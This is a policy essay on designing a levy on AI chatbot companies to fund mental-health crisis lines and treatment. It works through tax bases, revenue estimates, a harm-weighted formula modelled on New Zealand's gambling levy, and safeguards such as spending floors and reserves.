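Lawmakers would probably want to exempt small firms. Two taxes on social media companies, described in WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes* (2026), show a good and a bad way to do it. Chicago charges 50 cents a month for every active user after the first 100,000, so one more user never costs a company more than 50 cents a month. Illinois plans, from January, to charge nothing to a company with 999,999 users in the state but $165,000 a month to a company with a million. The millionth user would cost the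 company nearly $2 million a year, giving it a strong reason to stop growing or split the service in two.

Either exemption would leave out small companion apps, some of which may be riskier than ChatGPT. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to tax AI companies sets its threshold at $200 million in receipts from AI, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. A threshold makes sense for raising money, since collecting a few hundred dollars from a tiny app could cost more than it brings in. But safety rules should apply to apps of any size, because a user in the middle of a delusion needs the same protection however few others use the app.

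Open-weight models are harder to charge for. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, so when people run one on their own laptops, there is no supplier to bill and no way to count them as users. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a tax on AI use that would exempt open-source models and anything people run on their own devices, according to Digital Today. Exempting personal devices is sensible, since no tax office could collect the tax from their owners. But a company that runs a companion app with an open-weight model on its own servers still has customers, and it can pay the levy like any other app company. If the exemption covered such companies, others could avoid the levy by switching to open-weight models.

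A levy is hard to collect from foreign products mainly when no company in the country handles the payment. If a foreign app sells subscriptions through Apple's or Google's store, the store could deduct the levy along with its own commission. A free website run from abroad would escape the levy. New Zealand plans to license foreign online casinos and will charge them a duty of 16 percent of their gambling revenue from January 2027, according to Senet Group's *New Zealand releases Cabinet paper on Online Casino Gambling Bill*. A casino may accept the duty in return for the right to operate legally, but a country that doesn't license chatbots has less to offer their makers.

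### Revenue, users or time

Revenue is the easiest base to audit, but much of it has little to do with people in distress. A bank that buys Claude to write software creates almost no work for crisis lines. Anthropic dominates the market for business customers, according to Landymore, so a levy on all revenue could charge it heavily for sales that create little of that work. Counting only consumer revenue would avoid this but miss chatbots that come free with another product, such as the one Meta could offer inside Instagram.

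A charge per user would cover free products. It would need a standard definition of a user, or a company might count someone with a phone and a laptop twice and leave out everyone who chats without an account. Chicago's tax covers companies that collect data from more than 100,000 of the city's consumers in a year, according to Reed Smith's *NetChoice is first to challenge Chicago’s social media amusement tax* (2026). The weakness of a per-user charge is that the company would pay as much for someone who asks for a recipe once a month as for someone who talks to an AI companion for hours every night.

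Time in use would distinguish between those two people, and it may be more closely related to the harm. Stanford University's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* notes that several people have become delusional after intensive conversations with chatbots. But a chatbot that talked with a suicidal user for an hour and persuaded him to ring his sister would cost its developer more than one that ended the conversation after a minute. Companies would also have to agree on whether a chat left open on a screen counts as use.

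The number of people who seek help is the worst base for a levy, because a company could cut its bill by referring fewer of them. For a national levy, the number of users is probably slightly better than revenue, since so many people talk to chatbots without paying, but consumer revenue would do if companies could not agree on how to count users.

### How much a levy would raise

OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, Landymore reports. The table shows what a levy on all of that revenue would raise in a year. The federal budget for 988 is $534.6 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

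| Rate | Raised from OpenAI | Compared with 988's federal budget | Compared with all public budgets for 988 (about $900 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | 9% | 6% |
| 1% | $500 million | 94% | 56% |

An American levy on consumer products would collect much less. OpenAI's total includes revenue from businesses and customers abroad, and part of it is projected from recent use over a full year. If American consumers provided 40 percent of the total, the levy would raise $20 million at 0.1 percent and $200 million at 1 percent. The total may not grow quickly either, since OpenAI's growth has reportedly stalled (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

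Even $20 million would be useful. The Addiction Policy Forum lists a proposed federal budget of $544.6 million for 988 in fiscal 2027, only $10 million more than this year. A levy of $20 million would be twice that increase. It would also be four times the middle estimate of what ChatGPT's referrals cost American crisis lines, about $5 million a year, so some would be left for treatment after the call. At 1 percent, the levy would exceed the high estimate of that cost, $140 million. A legislature could defend that rate only by showing that chatbots cause a good deal of illness, or by treating the levy as a convenient tax on a rich industry.

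If 150 million Americans use ChatGPT, charging Chicago's rate of $6 per user a year would raise about $900 million, as much as all the public budgets for 988. A charge of just over 3 cents per user a year would cover the middle estimate.

### Splitting the bill between two kinds of product

New Zealand's levy formula could give riskier products a higher rate. Suppose a country has two classes of product, general assistants and companion apps, and wants to recover $120 million over three years. Assistants earn 95 percent of consumer revenue, or $57 billion over the period, and companion apps earn the other $3 billion. In a survey, assistants account for 75 percent of the people harmed by chatbots, and companion apps for 25 percent.

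With New Zealand's weights of 0.3 on revenue and 0.7 on harm, the assistants' share is (0.95 × 0.3) + (0.75 × 0.7) = 0.81, or $97.2 million. The companion apps' share is (0.05 × 0.3) + (0.25 × 0.7) = 0.19, or $22.8 million. Neither group has overpaid or underpaid yet, so each group's rate is its bill divided by its forecast revenue.

| Weight on revenue / harm | Assistants' bill | Assistants' rate | Companion apps' bill | Companion apps' rate |
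|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | $114.0 million | 0.20% | $6.0 million | 0.20% |
| 50 / 50 | $102.0 million | 0.18% | $18.0 million | 0.60% |
| 30 / 70 | $97.2 million | 0.17% | $22.8 million | 0.76% |

The example makes one change to New Zealand's formula, replacing the count of people who seek help from gambling services with a survey of the general population. A company cannot lower its share in that survey by hiding a helpline number. Chapman and colleagues recommend independent user surveys, along with experiments in which a company measures the effects of product changes by withholding them from a random group of users. Courts or regulators could require both, which would provide better figures for the formula.

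Companies could still dispute a survey's results. If 400 respondents said a chatbot had harmed them, the companion apps' 25 percent share could easily be off by four percentage points, which would raise or lower their bill by about $3.4 million. A respondent who blames a chatbot for a breakdown may also be mistaken about the cause.

The formula's correction for past underpayment would work badly for this industry. If companion apps earned $2.4 billion instead of $3 billion, they would pay about $4.6 million too little, and the next levy would add that sum to their bill. Most of the same casinos and pubs in New Zealand are still open three years later, but some companion apps may have closed by then, and the remaining companies would have to pay what the closed ones owed. Covering such losses from a reserve would be fairer.

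### Taxes and funds proposed so far

Chicago has come closest to paying for mental health care with a technology levy, though it charges social media companies rather than AI developers. WTTW News reported in December 2026 that the city expects $48.6 million from the tax that year, nearly 57 percent more than it first forecast. The city spent none of the 2026 money because it expected a lawsuit, and NetChoice, a technology trade group, did sue. Mayor Brandon Johnson now proposes to spend $66.2 million in 2027 and keep $31.2 million in reserve. If the city had to refund everything, it would need to find about $66 million elsewhere.

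The mayor's plan gives $41 million to the public health department, which would reopen a mental health clinic and send more counsellors and social workers, instead of police, to some 911 calls. The department would also use the money to track infectious diseases, and other revenue from the tax would go to violence prevention. These may be good uses, but the city had justified the tax by citing social media's effects on mental health. A levy with a narrower purpose written into law would be harder to spend on other things.

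NetChoice argues that the Chicago and Illinois taxes violate the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that stops states and cities from singling out electronic commerce for taxation. A state levy on chatbots would probably face the same challenge. Congress could avoid it by passing a national levy, because the act restricts only state and local governments.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-008* (2026) took an approach closer to the phone fees for 988. As introduced, it proposed a surcharge of up to 25 cents a month on internet accounts to pay for up to six therapy sessions per adult. If two million accounts paid the full amount, the surcharge would raise $6 million a year, enough to buy six sessions at $120 each for about 8,300 people. The bill provided for open meetings, public records and annual reports on who received grants. But the governor would appoint the whole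 board, which could expose it to the kind of interference that Thailand's health fund suffered. The households paying the surcharge would have no particular responsibility for anyone's illness.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026) proposes using money from technology lawsuits for public education, digital literacy, independent research and law enforcement. Laroia and Slaiman, the former Federal Trade Commission advisers who wrote it, explain the plan further in *Why We Need a 'Truth Campaign' for the AI Era* (2026). Victims would be compensated first. Because a legal remedy usually has to address the harm in the lawsuit, money from a case about a chatbot endangering children might pay for lessons on AI in schools. State legislatures could add money for wider purposes.

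This is a reasonable plan for prevention, and the "truth" campaign against smoking is a good precedent. But the main tobacco settlement payments for that work stopped after five years, although Laroia and Slaiman write that the settlement funded it "in perpetuity". A digital resilience fund would need either a large endowment or a guaranteed income to avoid the same problem. It would also do little for someone who needs a counsellor tonight, so a state that could not fund both prevention and counselling would have to choose. Advertising can reach a whole generation cheaply, but no trial has yet shown that lessons about chatbots prevent breakdowns.

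An opinion article in Fortune (2026) suggests a "Digital Harm Tax" on features such as autoplay and endless chat, with deductions for companies that protect children. This is close to Pigou's idea of taxing the harm itself. But it would be a poor way to fund a crisis line, because the tax would raise nothing if every company removed the features. Officials would also have to decide when a conversation becomes "endless", which is much harder than identifying autoplay.

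Most federal proposals to tax AI are about jobs and wealth. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would address job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden wants some of the revenue from a new excise tax to help displaced workers, and Sanders wants a one-time tax of 50 percent that companies would pay in shares, according to Fortune (2026). Such taxes could raise far more than crisis lines need. A legislature that passed one could set aside a small part for mental health instead of creating another levy, but crisis lines would then have to compete with the unemployed for the revenue.

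### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Failure it answers | Cost | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent commissioning | Some patients and clinicians distrusted gambling companies' donations | Staff, tendering and audits | A government may remove the board or award grants late |
| No company seats | Donors can steer what a funded body studies or says | Less technical knowledge on the board | Members may own shares in AI companies or hope to work for them |
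| A floor on existing public spending | Washington, D.C., moved treatment costs onto its opioid fund | Less freedom for legislatures in a recession | Inflation erodes a fixed floor |
| Multi-year grants and a reserve | British charities learned of grants 13 days before they began | Some money sits unspent | Lawmakers may take the reserve |
| Public accounts | About a fifth of opioid money was untraceable in 2024 | Paperwork, especially for small charities | Accurate accounts can hide replaced spending |
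| A ban on trading user data for money | Crisis Text Line gave data to a company it had created | Lost income | Donated software may store conversations |
| Funded evaluation | New Zealand went two decades without evaluating its whole strategy | Less money for services | Results may come late or count only activity |
| Periodic review | A levy can continue without evidence that it works | Uncertainty for services | Companies can lobby for cuts each time |

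The spending floor matters most and is the hardest to get right. Suppose a state spends $20 million a year on 988, prices rise by 3 percent and contacts rise by 15 percent. The next year, the state would need about $23.7 million to provide the same service. A floor of $20 million would let the service decline, but a floor of $23.7 million would make the state pay for all the extra contacts, including any that chatbots caused. A sensible compromise would raise the floor with prices, to $20.6 million, and use the levy to help pay for the extra contacts.

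A state that cuts its funding below the floor should have to repay the missing money the next year, and crisis centres should be able to sue if it refuses. Withholding the fund's grant would instead penalise the crisis line. If the state cut its $20 million to $17 million and the fund then withheld a $4 million grant, the line would lose $7 million. Legislators may resist a repayment rule, since it would bind them in the years when money is short.

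Companies can inform the board without sitting on it. New Zealand's law requires the government to consult treatment services and at least one representative of each kind of gambling business that pays the levy, according to extracts published by the New Zealand Gambling Commission. An AI fund could hold similar consultations in public. Its board members would also need to declare their investments, since Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market.

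A fund with an income of $40 million a year would need $20 million to hold six months' spending in reserve. If it set aside a tenth of its income, saving that much would take five years. Judging by Britain's experience, a government could build the reserve faster by collecting the levy for six months before the new grants began, as long as it kept existing grants going in the meantime. It could then award three-year grants, with a third ending each year, so that one late decision would not threaten every charity at once.

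Sill (2026), in *States must publicly track and show how they spend Meta’s settlement money*, argues for public accounts of the Meta payments. The most useful accounts would list every funder and show each service's whole budget for the year before and the year after a grant. Readers could then see if a state withdrew $5 million of its own funding when a service received a $5 million grant. Small charities could file a one-page version.

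A ban on selling conversations would still need to allow some research. Studies of real crisis conversations could make chatbots safer, and a complete ban on sharing would prevent those studies. Independent researchers could apply for access with callers' consent. The crisis line would receive no payment, and the developer would see only the published results. Asking for consent during a crisis is awkward, so the line would probably have to ask afterwards and accept that many people would not reply.

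Spending 4 percent of a $40 million fund on evaluation would take $1.6 million a year, which could otherwise pay for about 14,500 crisis conversations at $110 each. But without evaluation, the fund might spend many times as much on something that doesn't work. The fund could start its grants in half of the eligible crisis centres, chosen at random, and extend them to the rest a year later. If answer times improved more in the first group during that year, the grants would be the likely reason. The law should set a date for publishing the results and allow no increase in the levy until they are published.

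The review should also assess whether the levy is still needed. If better data showed that chatbots reduce the work of crisis lines, added calls would no longer be a reason for the levy, and the rate should fall unless some other harm justified it. The services should not be the only judges of this, because they would lose money by reporting that chatbots helped.

### Would the money add counsellors?

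Most 988 centres say they cannot afford to hire, but more money does not always produce more counsellors. For example, a centre with 40 counsellors and ten vacancies might lose 16 counsellors a year and be able to recruit and train only 16. If a levy paid for ten more posts, the centre would have 20 vacancies and still only 40 counsellors.

The same money might do more if spent on higher pay. Ten posts at $70,000 each cost $700,000, which would give each of the 40 counsellors a rise of $17,500. If this cut departures from 16 to 10 while recruitment stayed the same, the centre would have 46 counsellors a year later. The effect could easily be smaller, since people also leave because the work is stressful. Shorter shifts and better supervision, which also cost money, might keep some of them.

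New posts can also move the shortage elsewhere. If a crisis line hires a therapist from a local clinic, more callers get an answer but the clinic's patients wait longer. Crisis lines are easier to expand than treatment because they can train people who are not therapists. At Samaritans, for example, volunteers answer the phones. For treatment, Colorado's bill would have allowed therapists still working towards a licence to provide the paid sessions, which would have made more hours available without waiting for new graduates.

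The Chicago mayor's proposed budget would use the social media tax to hire 178 people in the public health department, though some of them would work on infectious diseases. If the council approves the plan, the city could publish how many posts it has filled after a year and where the new staff worked before. If it has filled few posts, or has hired many people from local clinics, that would suggest that an AI fund should spend its first grants on training and pay for new posts only when the trainees are ready.
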